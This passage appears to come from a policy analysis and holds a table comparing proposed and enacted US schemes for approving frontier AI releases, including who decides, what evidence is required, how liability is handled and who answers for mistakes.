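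An approval that expires, names the risks it covers and does not limit lawsuits would address most of the incentive problems at release and afterwards, but administering it would require a larger and better-paid staff than CAISI has.

| Design and status | Who decides | If nobody decides | Evidence required | Liability | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter plan (framework, not introduced) | Federal officials | High-risk system stays off the market | Tests in government facilities | New duty to prevent public harm | Officials who approve; executives who sign false certificates |
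| Secure AI Act, S. 5061 (introduced) | The developer, after NSA access | Release goes ahead | 21 days of access for testing | Left to existing law | Mainly the developer |
| Senate negotiators' draft (no text published by mid-September) | The government, with review in court | Model stays available | Possibly proof of reasonable steps | Duty of care; victims' right to use it unsettled | Unsettled |
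| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (in committee; being rewritten) | The commerce secretary, with review in court | Model stays available, and orders expire | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | General injury law preserved | The secretary for an order; the certifier for a false report |
| Anthropic's draft (private, not introduced) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Model stays available | Foreseeable, near-term risk above a high threshold | No shield reported | The department for not asking; the judge for the ruling |
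| Ball's certification (research proposal) | A private certifier, if the developer opts in | Release goes ahead without protection | Proof of a heightened standard of care | No claims over customers' misuse | The certifier, through its licence |
| Connecticut's pilot (enacted) | A private certifier approved by the state | Release goes ahead | The certifier's assessment | Certification helps the company but is not a full shield | The developer, and possibly the certifier |
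| Expiring approval for named risks, with liability intact (a combination, not a bill) | The regulator | Model stays off the market, or approval lapses | Tests for each named risk, repeated at renewal | Unchanged | The official who signs, and the developer in court |
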